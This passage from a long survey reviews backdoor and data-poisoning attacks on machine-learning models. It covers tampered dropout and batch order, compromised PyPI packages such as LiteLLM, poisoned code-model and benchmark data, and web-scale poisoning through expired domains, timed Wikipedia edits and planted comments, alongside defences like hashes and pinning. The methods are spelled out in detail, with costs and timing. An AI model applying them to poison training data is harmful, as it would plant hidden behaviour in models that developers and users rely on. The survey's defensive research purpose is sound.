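| Flag-like pattern over the whole image | 69% to 91% | 49% to 68% |
| Nine white lines at the top | 22% to 34% | 16% to 18% |

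Clean accuracy stayed close to that of a normal network, but the success rate varied a lot with the attacker's target class, with a standard deviation of 13 points for the 91% and 19 points for the 68%. Both triggers were also large, affecting 30% of the image, whereas Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used a single pixel. The white lines hardly worked for a black-box attacker.

The backdoor attack by Shumailov and colleagues requires batch replacement, in which some samples appear repeatedly and others not at all, so it doesn't quite fit their description of attacks that change only the order of the data. A developer who logged which samples the program used could notice the repeated and missing ones. The attacks that use every sample exactly once would pass this check, but they only reduce accuracy. The black-box attacker also has to train a second network during the run, and the extra computation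 might be hard to hide in a disk or an operating system.

### Choosing which units to drop

*Dropout Attacks* (Yuan, Oprea and Tan, 2023) gives the attacker even less control. Dropout is a common training technique that sets a random share of a layer's units to zero at each step (half by default in PyTorch), so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. The attacker may choose which units to drop, but has to drop the expected number and leave the others with their proper values, so someone who logged each operation's inputs and outputs would find nothing that breaks the rules.

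They built four versions of the attack:

- **Dropping the most active units.** This almost stopped the network from learning. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 82.8% to 10.5%, about the same as guessing.
- **Dropping every sample of one class.** On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the network never recognised an apple, although it had previously recognised 80.2% of them. Overall accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, to 59.7%.
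- **Separating some units.** The attacker reserves a tenth of the layer's units and lets them learn only from a few samples of one class, so that they always add to the score for that class. On CIFAR-100, the share of "apple" answers that were correct fell from 81.7% to 47.1%. Overall accuracy was 61.2%, against 60.9% without the attack.
- **Separating units without the labels.** The attacker groups similar samples and lets the separated units learn from one group. This works without access to the labels, but the attacker can't choose the class.

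For the third version, Yuan and colleagues compare the best of several attacked runs with the average of five normal ones. This is reasonable if the attacker can repeat the training and pick the best result, but an attacker who has only slipped code into a library can't do that.

None of these is a backdoor in the sense used here, because there is no trigger and the separated units affect the answer on every input. The attack could still do harm, for instance by making a filter pass too many offensive images, but a developer who tested each class separately would see the damage. Goldwasser and colleagues showed with their random-feature construction that tampered randomness can plant a true backdoor in some shallow networks, but Yuan and colleagues didn't attempt this.

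They also acknowledge that their implementation took about as much effort as modifying the training framework. An attacker who can modify the framework could instead change the loss and get a real backdoor. Manipulating dropout makes more sense when the victim monitors the other operations, or when a cloud company wants to be able to blame chance.

### Compromised machine-learning packages, 2022 to 2026

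All these attacks require someone to get malicious code onto a machine that trains models. This has happened several times through PyPI, the public index from which most Python programmers install software.

In December 2022, an attacker uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI. The nightly version of PyTorch, which its developers build every day from the newest code, depended on a package with the same name that PyTorch kept on its own server. Pip gave PyPI's version priority, so anyone who installed the nightly version with pip on Linux between 25 and 30 December got the malicious package. The stable version was not affected.

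The malicious program collected the user's name, system settings, secret login keys and up to 1,000 files from their home folder. It sent them out disguised as DNS lookups. It ran only when a user's code loaded the triton package, which PyTorch didn't do by default. According to Wiz (2022), the package's creator later said they had meant no harm and had deleted the data.

Two years later, an attacker compromised Ultralytics, a package for training and running the YOLO image-recognition models. The attacker first took over the project's automated publishing process on GitHub and then obtained the token that allows uploads to PyPI, according to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024). Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, report that the four malicious versions installed XMRig, which mines cryptocurrency on the victim's computer.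 The first version was available for about 12 hours and the second for one hour, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024).

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that lets an application switch between language models from different companies and that had more than 95 million downloads a month. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* describes malware that stole passwords and keys, tried to spread to other machines and installed a conventional backdoor, a program that lets an intruder back into a computer. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) reports that investigators traced the attack to a compromised maintainer account.

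Similar cases followed in 2026. In April, an attacker exploited a flaw in the publishing process of elementary-data, a tool for monitoring data pipelines, to release a version that stole credentials, according to TechRadar's *Top open source PyPI package with over 1 million downloads each month*. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, described a second attack on LiteLLM in October. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*, reported that in November attackers released two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework in about half an hour, again to steal logins.

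None of these reports describes malicious code that planted a backdoor in a model. The attackers took credentials or computing power, which they could use or sell at once. Investigators examined the malicious packages, so they would probably have found a change to the loss. Such a change is harder to rule out in packages that nobody has had a reason to examine. A few altered lines in a loss function would attract much less attention than mining, which uses a lot of processing power, or theft, which has to send files off the machine. The first person to report the LiteLLM attack did so after the malware badly disrupted his computer.

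The attackers also had more access than the blind attacker in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiments. The fake torchtriton package sent files to its maker, so similar code could have sent back training data or a finished model. The package doesn't have to be a training library. LiteLLM isn't one, but its second malicious version in March and the one in October both ran whenever any Python program started in the same environment. On a machine that also trained models, they would have run alongside the training program.

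A backdoor planted this way could outlast the malicious package. Sonatype, a security company quoted by Help Net Security, advises removing the package, replacing all credentials and, in many cases, rebuilding the affected machines. These steps would not remove the backdoor from a model trained while the package was installed. The developer would have to discard the model and train again with clean software.

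### Code review, fixed versions and repeated training

Malicious training code is risky for the attacker because people can read it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say that inspection can reveal their attack, and they urge developers to review every change carefully and write tests for backdoor code. Gao and colleagues caution that loss code is difficult to audit and test in practice.

A basic test that runs the loss function on a fixed batch and compares the result with a known value might miss the attack. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained on ImageNet from scratch, the malicious code stayed inactive until the loss fell below 2. An untrained network that gives each of 1,000 classes the same probability has a loss of ln 1,000, about 6.9, so a test on such a network would return the expected value. The developer would also need to test a trained network, and to repeat the test in case the code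 attacks only some batches.

Reviewing the public source code also misses malicious code that is only in the published package. The attacker added the first malicious Ultralytics code during the automated publishing process, and uploaded the last two versions directly to PyPI. PyPI recommends attestations, which are signed records of how and from which source a package was built, and says they made the Ultralytics attack easier to investigate. Attestations can expose a file uploaded by hand with a stolen token, but they are less useful when the attacker has taken over the publishing process, which would then sign the malicious version.

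Developers can also pin their dependencies, which means recording the exact version of every package, preferably with a hash of the file, and installing nothing else. A team that had pinned LiteLLM to version 1.82.6, the last clean one before the March attack, would not have received the two malicious versions. Checking the hash would also have blocked the fake torchtriton package, whatever its version number. Most of the malicious versions were available for only hours or days, so waiting a week before each update would also have avoided them. But pinning doesn't help if the chosen version already contains an unnoticed backdoor, and it delays security fixes.

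Repeating the training is a weaker check here than against a dishonest cloud company. If the auditor uses the same poisoned library, the second run produces the same backdoor and the results match. The auditor would have to use a separately written loss function, or a copy of the library from before the suspected change, on a machine that never had the malicious package. Even then, rounding differences between processors would make it harder to tell whether a mismatch came from an attack.

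To detect attacks on sample order and dropout, the auditor also needs to know which random choices an honest program would have made. Shumailov and colleagues argue that developers should be able to show where the randomness in their batches came from. Yuan and colleagues suggest generating the random numbers in protected hardware that signs them, or with a verifiable random function, a cryptographic method that supplies a proof with each number. But if the attacker has also changed the training program, proof of the numbers' origin can't guarantee that the program uses them faithfully.

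## Poisoned datasets: what an attacker who controls only data must know

A data-only attacker gets some samples into the victim's training set and controls nothing else. The victim chooses the architecture and settings, runs their own training code and collects the rest of the data. Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026) call this the poison-only threat model in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*. They point out that models of program code often learn from public repositories, forums and benchmarks, which outsiders can partly influence.

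Papers that assume this attacker often treat control over samples, control over labels, and knowledge of the victim's model and data as a single assumption. Suppose an attacker posts photographs of stop signs with a yellow sticker, and a company collects them for training. The attacker controls those samples. If the company takes labels from captions, the attacker can also label the pictures "speed limit", but the company's own annotators would label them "stop". The attacker may also know a lot about the company's network, for instance if the company fine-tunes an open model.

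### Face recognition without knowledge of the model

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes an attacker who doesn't know the architecture, the weights or any of the victim's training data, and can add only a small number of samples. The victim is a face-recognition system that controls access to a building, and the attacker wants the system to mistake them for an employee with more access.

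Chen and colleagues used about 600,000 images of 1,283 people from YouTube videos in their experiments. They made the poison from images that were not in the victim's clean training set. They counted an attack as successful only if the network gave the target person a probability above 85%.

The least demanding attack uses a single photograph as the trigger. The attacker makes five copies, changes each pixel value at random by up to 5 levels out of 255, and labels the copies with the target person's name. In all ten repetitions, the trained network identified the photograph and 20 new noisy copies as the target. Its accuracy on ordinary faces was 97.50% to 97.85%, compared with 97.83% for a clean network. But the test images were near-copies of the poisoned training images, so the network only had to memorise one picture.

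A trigger that works on any face takes more samples. For one such attack, Chen and colleagues added purple sunglasses to pictures of various people and labelled them all as the target. With 57 of these images, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time. They could also make the sunglasses faint by blending each pixel of the trigger, k, with the original pixel, x:

αk + (1 − α)x

With α = 0.2, blending a dark sunglasses pixel of 40 into a skin pixel of 200 gives 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 200 = 168, which looks like a light shadow. The sunglasses need to be faint only in the training images, and the attacker wears fully visible ones at the door. Poisoning with 57 of these faint images still gave a success rate above 90%.

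Other triggers were much less effective. With faint black-framed reading glasses in the largest size, 57 images gave a success rate of only 7%, though 577 images were enough for every pair of glasses tested. An attacker with no access to the victim's network could measure this difference in advance only on a network of their own.

Chen and colleagues also photographed five friends wearing real glasses. They tested the attack on each person after poisoning the training set with 20 photographs of the other four and some digitally edited images. With sunglasses and 40 poisoned images in total, the attack worked on every photograph of two of the friends. For the other three, it still failed on some photographs with 200 poisoned images.

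Fifty-seven poisoned images are only about 0.01% of 600,000, but they would make up roughly a tenth of the images labelled with a typical target's name, because the dataset averages about 470 images per person. The training program also drew 90 images of each person in every epoch, however many the dataset contained, so about ten of the target's 90 would have carried the trigger.

This attacker knows nothing about the model but sets the labels. Chen and colleagues have in mind an insider or intruder in the team that collects and annotates the data. An outsider could not use the same method if honest annotators labeled the pictures.

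### Poisoning with correct labels

False labels also make the poison easier to find. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images from CIFAR-10 and used it to check a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of which had a trigger and a false label. They looked through the 300 images with the highest loss and found about 20 of the poisoned ones, most of them obviously mislabelled. A random sample of 300 would have contained fewer than one poisoned image on average.

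A clean-label attack avoids this problem and also suits an outsider who can't choose the labels. The simplest version adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, such as photos of birds labelled "bird". Turner and colleagues found that this hardly works. Even with the trigger on 1,250 images, a quarter of the class, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes.

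A network learns little about a trigger in the corner of an easily recognised bird picture, because it can recognise the bird without the trigger. With the usual cross-entropy loss, an image pushes up the score for its label with strength 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already gives that label. If an ordinary bird picture has p = 0.98, its push is only 0.02. If the bird is hard to recognise and p is 0.2, the push is 0.8, forty times as strong, and the trigger is the easiest clue to learn.

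Turner and colleagues therefore altered the images to make them harder to classify before adding the trigger. For an image x with correct label y, they searched for an altered image x′ that solves

maximise L(x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here L is the loss of a separate network that the attacker has already trained, and ε limits the size of the change. The attacker makes an adversarial example in the usual way, then adds it to the training set. Turner and colleagues set ε to 300, or about 5 brightness levels out of 255 if the change is spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image. All the altered images they inspected still matched their labels.

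With 75 such images, or 0.15% of the training set, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the classes. The same number of images with false labels had been very effective in the paper's reproduction of BadNets. When the trigger was also faint, the attack needed at least 300 images. As in the face-recognition experiments, the attacker could use a stronger trigger after deployment. Wherever the faint trigger worked more than 20% of the time, a fully visible one worked almost always.

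They also tried a generative model that moved each image part of the way towards another class. This worked less well, perhaps because the images came out blurry. A network can learn to use the trigger when an image contains little else, but that doesn't train it to rely on the trigger when the image clearly shows something else. Adversarial changes add features of a wrong class, so during training the network has to learn to give the trigger more weight than those features.

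The attacker needs to know more here than in the face-recognition attack. Turner and colleagues generally assume that the attacker knows the architecture and training procedure and has similar data. The training procedure mattered because randomly flipping and cropping the images made a trigger in one corner almost useless. Copying the trigger into all four corners solved the problem. Flips and crops are standard, so an attacker could guess that a developer uses them.

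In a harder test, Turner and colleagues computed the changes on a network with a quite different architecture, trained on another dataset with the same ten classes. The attack was weaker but clearly better than adding a trigger to otherwise unaltered, correctly labelled images.

### Surrogate models and why transfer can fail

A surrogate model is a network the attacker trains to stand in for the victim's. The attacker designs the poison on the surrogate and relies on the poison to transfer, meaning that it also works on the victim's model.

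Chang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between different collections of Python code in *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation*. In one task, the victim's model learns to suggest a name for a function from the code inside it. The attacker publishes functions named "load_data" and renames the variables in them to form the trigger, using the surrogate model to choose different variable names for each function. The function's name is the label, so an outsider who publishes the function controls its label.

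The table gives the attack success rate against one victim model, PLBART, trained on older files from GitHub. STAB is the new attack, and AFRAIDOOR is an earlier one of the same kind.

| Data used to train the surrogate | AFRAIDOOR | STAB |
|---|---|---|
| The same collection as the victim's | 76.5% | 77.2% |
| Another collection of functions from GitHub | 65.6% | 76.9% |
| Published Python packages | 63.3% | 76.6% |

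AFRAIDOOR lost 11 to 13 points when the surrogate's data came from elsewhere. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the surrogate's loss. Two surrogates can have the same low loss, but a slight change to the weights may barely affect one and make the other much worse. The sensitive surrogate depends on peculiarities of its own training data, and a trigger designed on it may exploit peculiarities that the victim's model, with different data and weights, may not share.

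STAB therefore trains the surrogate to keep its loss low even after the worst small change δ to its weights θ:

minimise over θ the maximum of L(θ + δ), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

Without this step, the average success rate across the three surrogates fell from 76.9% to 72.2%. AFRAIDOOR averaged 68.5%, so the special training accounts for a little over half of STAB's improvement over it. STAB also chooses all the new variable names together rather than one at a time, as AFRAIDOOR does.

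An attacker could avoid surrogates by inserting the same useless line of code every time, such as an instruction that runs only under an impossible condition. Such triggers transfer well, but the detector KillBadCode found nearly all of them and reduced the attack's success to zero. STAB still succeeded 70% of the time against the PLBART model in the table after the same filtering. The attacker therefore needs the surrogate mainly to hide the trigger. They also need many samples, because the default poisoning rate of 5% means 2,500 of the victim's 50,000 functions.

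Lee and colleagues use a surrogate to reduce that number by choosing which samples to poison. In one of their tasks, the victim's model decides whether a piece of code has a security flaw, and the attacker wants it to classify flawed code as safe. For each candidate, they measure the surrogate's probability of "safe" with the trigger present (p₁) and with the trigger masked or replaced by something harmless (p₀). The score is

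|ln p₁ − ln p₀|

A sample with p₁ = 0.6 and p₀ = 0.3 scores 0.69, while one with p₁ = 0.90 and p₀ = 0.85 scores only 0.06. The attacker prefers the first sample because the trigger has more influence on its answer.

With one inserted statement as the trigger, the scoring method reached a success rate of 70.7% at a poisoning rate of 0.1% (21 of 21,854 samples). A model without poisoning already misses 56.7% of the flawed samples with that statement, so the scoring method added only 14.0 points. Random selection added 3.9.

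In the main experiments, the surrogate has the same architecture, settings and training data as the victim's model. Lee and colleagues also test a surrogate with a different architecture, one with a different learning rate and batch size, and one trained on only part of the victim's data. They report that using a different architecture reduced the attack's performance by at most 3 points. Their attacker replaces existing samples in the victim's dataset with poisoned versions and also sets the labels, and so has more control than an outsider who can only contribute new code for others to assess.

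### Grading partial knowledge

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, argue that "white-box" and "black-box" are too crude for attackers like these. Their scheme, FAIL, grades an attacker on four points:

- Features: which properties of an input can the attacker see?
- Algorithm: does the attacker know the type of model, the training method or the weights?
- Instances: how much of the training data does the attacker have, and is it enough to train a good surrogate?
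- Leverage: which features can the attacker change, and with what side effects?

One example is a system that uses Twitter posts and public databases to predict which software flaws criminals will exploit. An attacker can't add a flaw to the official database or change its severity rating, but can post about existing flaws, which changes features such as how often a certain word appears. Even with perfect knowledge of the algorithm and the data, this attacker may have little influence over the system's predictions.

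Surrogates can also mislead attackers about their chances of success. Suciu and colleagues tested this with adversarial examples for handwritten digits. An attacker who had only seen images without their outer three pixels fooled their surrogate 67% of the time but the victim's network only 3% of the time. When the surrogate had one layer fewer than the victim's network, the rates were 99% and 10%. These tests changed inputs after training, so they don't measure how well poison transfers, but an attacker who tests poison only on a surrogate could be similarly overconfident.

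FAIL doesn't grade control over labels. Suciu and colleagues assume that their poisoning attacker never has it, and they treat the number of samples as a budget constraint. Their attack, StingRay, makes a model misclassify one chosen input and has no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor, but their test of it gives an idea of how often an attacker gets the desired label without setting it. They added features of malicious Android apps to harmless ones and submitted the results to VirusTotal, which combines the verdicts of many antivirus programs. Of the altered apps whose originals VirusTotal still rated harmless, 89% were rated harmless too.

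### BenchDoor: data that developers want to use

Besides designing the poison, an attacker must get developers to use the data. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, October 2026) describes attackers who offer data that improves a model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, but also contains a backdoor. These attackers need to know which scores developers want to improve, but don't need to know the victim's model.

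Wu and colleagues distinguish three attackers by what they control. The first supplies training data but can't change the test. The second controls only the test questions, which matters if developers train on them. Developers might train on the questions directly, or they might have a language model rewrite them first and then perhaps remove any rewritten question that is too similar to an original. The third attacker controls both the training data and the test.

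They fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B, on three tasks:

- In a multiple-choice test, the trigger was the use of labels such as "(A)" instead of "A.", and the payload was to choose the first answer. The poisoning rate was 5%.
- In a test that classifies the mood of tweets, the trigger was any text about AI, and the payload was the answer "negative". The rate was 10%.
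- In a test of whether models answer harmless questions on sensitive subjects, the trigger was a request about preventing self-harm or reducing the harm from drugs, and the payload was a refusal. The rate was 2%.

The table gives the range over both models and all three tasks.

| The attacker controls | The developer trains on | Gain in benchmark score (points) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
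| Training data | The training data | 2.3 to 37.3 | 91.7% to 100% |
| Test data | The test questions | 19.4 to 53.2 | 87.3% to 100% |
| Test data | Rewritten test questions | 19.2 to 42.8 | 94.3% to 100% |
| Test data | Rewritten questions, without close copies | 17.5 to 42.1 | 90.3% to 100% |
| Both | The training data | 14.8 to 46.8 | 82.3% to 100% |

An attacker who expects developers to rewrite the data has to choose a trigger that is part of the format or the meaning. When three language models rewrote the multiple-choice questions, they always kept the brackets around the letters and nearly always kept AI as the subject. They removed all the rare words and almost all the invisible characters that Wu and colleagues tried as triggers.

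An attacker who controls both the training and test data can also make a model falsely appear to improve. In the multiple-choice task, Wu and colleagues wrote the instruction in four equivalent ways and matched each wording to one position of the correct answer. The models learned this shortcut from the training data and scored over 99% on the test. Unlike the BadNets customer, who had a private validation set, this developer judges the model on the attacker's test.

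The gains are weaker evidence that developers would choose the poisoned data. For the multiple-choice and tweet tasks, Wu and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models with models that had no further training, but a developer would probably compare several training datasets, and a clean one might do better. On the unmodified test, a higher poisoning rate reduced the gain. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure whether anyone would adopt the data, and they ran each configuration only once.

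The training method matters too. Wu and colleagues also tried preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. With 10% of the pairs poisoned, the attack succeeded at most 30% of the time. The models had learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all the training pairs, but they often didn't produce such answers to new questions.

Two existing filters found few or none of the poisoned samples. One of them looks for samples with a high loss, computed with the model after it has trained on the poisoned data. By then the model has learned the backdoor, so the poisoned samples have an unusually low loss. The results suggest looking for low losses instead. In two of the three tasks, every poisoned sample in the comparison had a lower loss than every clean sample, so such a filter would have separated them perfectly. Turner and colleagues were able to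 find mislabelled images by their high loss because their classifier was trained only on clean data.

The table below compares the backdoor attacks. The success rates come from different tasks and different ways of counting success, so small differences between them mean little.

| Attack | Control over samples | Control over labels | Knowledge of the victim | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
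| Chen and colleagues, sunglasses | Adds 57 images | Yes, false labels | None | About 90% |
| Turner and colleagues, visible trigger | Alters 75 images | None needed | Architecture, training procedure and similar data | Over 50% for half the classes |
| Chang and colleagues, function names | Supplies 5% of the training set | Yes, through the function's name | Similar public code, but not the model | About 77% on older GitHub files |
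| Lee and colleagues, inserted statement | Replaces 0.1% of the training set | Yes, false labels | Architecture, settings and training data | 71%, against 57% without poisoning |
| Wu and colleagues, training data only | Supplies a dataset with 2% to 10% poison | Yes, false labels | The benchmark, but not the model | 92% to 100% |

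## Poisoned datasets: how an outsider gets samples into web-scale training data

Most poisoning experiments start with the attacker's samples already in the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an outsider could get them there. The attacker has little money and no inside knowledge, and relies on public information about which web pages a dataset uses or when someone will copy them. The people who compile, publish and download the data are all honest.

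### Buying expired domains

Many image datasets are too large, or raise too many copyright and privacy problems, to distribute directly. Their publishers instead release a list of links, each with a caption or label, and users download the images from the original websites. LAION-5B, for instance, is a list of five billion links with captions.

The images behind the links can change after the publisher has compiled the list. If a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put a different image at the old address. People who download the dataset after that get the new image with the old caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and later users see different data. The buyer doesn't need to know who will download the dataset or when.

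To find out how much data was for sale, they looked up every domain in ten datasets in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. They then ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar. The table shows eight of the datasets, and the last column gives minimum values.

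| Dataset | Year | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
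| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |

An attacker could control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, by buying expired domains for $60 a year. Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but new ones have them too. COYO-700M came out while Carlini and colleagues were writing their paper, and on the day of its release an attacker could already buy control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000. The publisher had taken nearly a year to collect the links, and some of the domains had expired in the meantime.

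An attacker who buys a dataset's expired domains can poison only copies downloaded after the purchase. To count such downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They counted a download if one IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains and at least half of that address's requests were for that dataset. By this measure, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. They poisoned none, because their server answered every image request with a "not found" error.

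Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used the attack. In CC-3M, only one domain had both a new owner and different images, and it belonged to a domain dealer who showed adverts on it. In LAION-400M, about 4 million domains had at least one changed image. The researchers checked a few thousand of these and found nothing malicious, but the unchecked domains could easily have included a small attack.

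The buyer can't change the captions, but can choose domains whose images have captions that already suit the attack. Carlini and colleagues tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, all on domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. A model trained on this copy gave a chosen image the attacker's label 60% of the time. In a second test, the attack made a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsuitable more than 90% of the time. Neither attack is a backdoor, because each affects only one particular image.

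### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia doesn't allow developers to crawl its live site, so they train on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. Snapshots of the English edition start on the 1st and 20th of each month. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time is unlikely to end up in training data. But if an attacker edits an article just before the snapshot program copies it, the edit stays in that snapshot even after an editor reverts it. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning poisoning.

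The attacker has to predict when the program will copy a given article. A snapshot takes nearly a day, and several programs work through the articles in order of their ID numbers at almost the same pace each time. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, publishes the start time. The prediction is therefore

copying time ≈ start of this snapshot + (copying time in the last snapshot − start of the last snapshot)

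If the last snapshot started at midnight and reached an article at 09:20, and the next one starts at 02:00, the attacker should expect it to reach the article at about 11:20.

Wikipedia doesn't publish when it copied each article into a snapshot, but an attacker can estimate the time from the article's edit history. Wikipedia must have copied the article after the last edit that is in the snapshot and before the first edit that is missing. Edits to the articles copied just before and after it narrow this interval further. Carlini and colleagues estimated past copying times to within 27 minutes on average, and most of their predictions for the next snapshot were within about 30 minutes of the times they estimated afterward.

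Carlini and colleagues then examined 18 months of edits to see how quickly editors reverted bad ones. About 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. An attacker must edit an article before the snapshot copies it, but late enough that editors don't revert the change first. For each article, they counted an edit as a failure if it came after the earliest possible copying time. Otherwise, they used the probability that it would last until the latest possible copying time. They averaged these results over all articles for different timings, and the best timing gave an average success probability of 6.5%.

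The 6.5% figure is the share of attempted edits that would get into the snapshot. An attacker who edited 1,000 articles could expect about 65 successes, but would have to edit every article to poison 6.5% of Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues say that editing limits and IP address bans would probably prevent that. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US NSA, the FBI and British, Australian and New Zealand partners, says that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia, without mentioning that they would have to edit every article.

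The estimate may be too low for an attacker with a few chosen articles. It assumes a single attempt per article and the copying time least favourable to the attacker. It is also based only on edits that someone reverted, and a subtle change that no editor notices would last longer. On the other hand, Carlini and colleagues chose the best timing with hindsight, which may make the estimate too high.

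Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis for 35 other languages, and 22 of those Wikipedias were easier to poison than the English one. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, which makes the timing more predictable. The researchers didn't edit any articles because they considered it unethical to test how quickly volunteers would remove malicious changes.

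### Content hashes and safer snapshots

To prevent split-view poisoning, a publisher can add a hash of each image to the list, so that the user's download program can discard any image that doesn't match. Carlini and colleagues contacted the publishers of all the datasets, and six datasets now come with such hashes: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests they logged.

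The hash check discards many harmless images because websites often resize or re-encode them. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the available images. A perceptual hash, which changes little when an image is resized, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match it.

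Hashes also offer no protection unless someone checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but Carlini and colleagues looked at the six most popular download scripts for each dataset and found only one that could verify them. Three large datasets released after the first version of their paper had no hashes.

Carlini and colleagues proposed copying Wikipedia articles in random order when making a snapshot, so that an attacker can't predict when to edit. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism. If the snapshot took 24 hours, an edit made at a random time would have to survive much longer than 2.5 hours to be copied for most articles. The researchers estimate that about 90% of articles would be safe, assuming the attacker doesn't use new accounts to repeat the edit.

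Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in that time. Of the bad edits that editors eventually revert, they revert about 50% within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a fifth as many would remain after a day as after five minutes. Developers would get slightly older text. Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues don't report that it adopted either proposal. The NSA still recommended both in 2025.

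None of this helps much with a general crawl of the web. As with checkpoints, a hash doesn't help if the page was malicious from the start. A crawl also has no trusted earlier copy to compare the page with, and no editors who review every change. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a caption only if it appears with the same image on many websites, so an attacker would have to control many of them. The NSA goes further, advising organisations that can't check web-crawled data not to use it for now.

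Developers also need to know which version of a dataset went into which model. *TAIBOM* (2025) points out that SPDX, a common format for listing the components of software, can store a file's hash but has no structured way to record a dataset's versions and history. It proposes signed declarations of training datasets to fill this gap.

### How many planted comments survive filtering

Wikipedia made up more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, but it makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open dataset. Nearly all the other documents come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. An outsider can't be sure which pages Common Crawl will copy, and developers discard most of what it collects.

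In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment on someone else's web page would make it into training data. They looked for comment sections in 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl. They replaced existing comments in the archived copies with short questions and answers, then ran the pages through the software used to prepare Dolma 3. They posted nothing on real websites.

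| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% |
| The page passes tests for English | 40.4% |
| The page passes a quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All stages | 0.13% |

The filters mostly rejected pages for reasons unrelated to the poison. Pages with their original comments passed the last three stages 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for poisoned pages. Removing duplicate documents made no difference. It compares whole documents, so the same comment under different articles would not necessarily count as a duplicate.

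In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough for a backdoor. To get that many into the dataset, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages. Most of those pages have no comments, so the attacker would need to post only about 6,300 times. That assumes the sites accept the comments and Common Crawl copies the pages afterwards. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that bot protection could make posting harder and that other developers may filter their data differently.

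They also stress that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. But to reach 0.13%, an attacker would have to comment on every suitable page, which is about 68 million comments for a crawl of two billion pages.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed poison meant to make a model produce nonsense or repeat its instructions, but kept about two thirds of the planted opinions. Rewriting would probably weaken backdoors with unnatural triggers most, as it did when Wu and colleagues had models rewrite their poisoned benchmark questions. Online adverts proved useless for planting text because they need JavaScript to load, and Common Crawl doesn't run it.

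Text that survives filtering may still have little effect on the finished model. Graf and colleagues trained models on text containing planted opinions, such as the claim that Citroën is better than Renault. When these opinions made up 0.1% of the training text, the largest model favoured the attacker's choice in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% without poison. After further training on clean conversations, the figures fell to 54.0% with poison and 51.3% without. The opinions had no trigger, so the experiment doesn't show whether a backdoor would fade too.

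### Attempts to seed the web for language models

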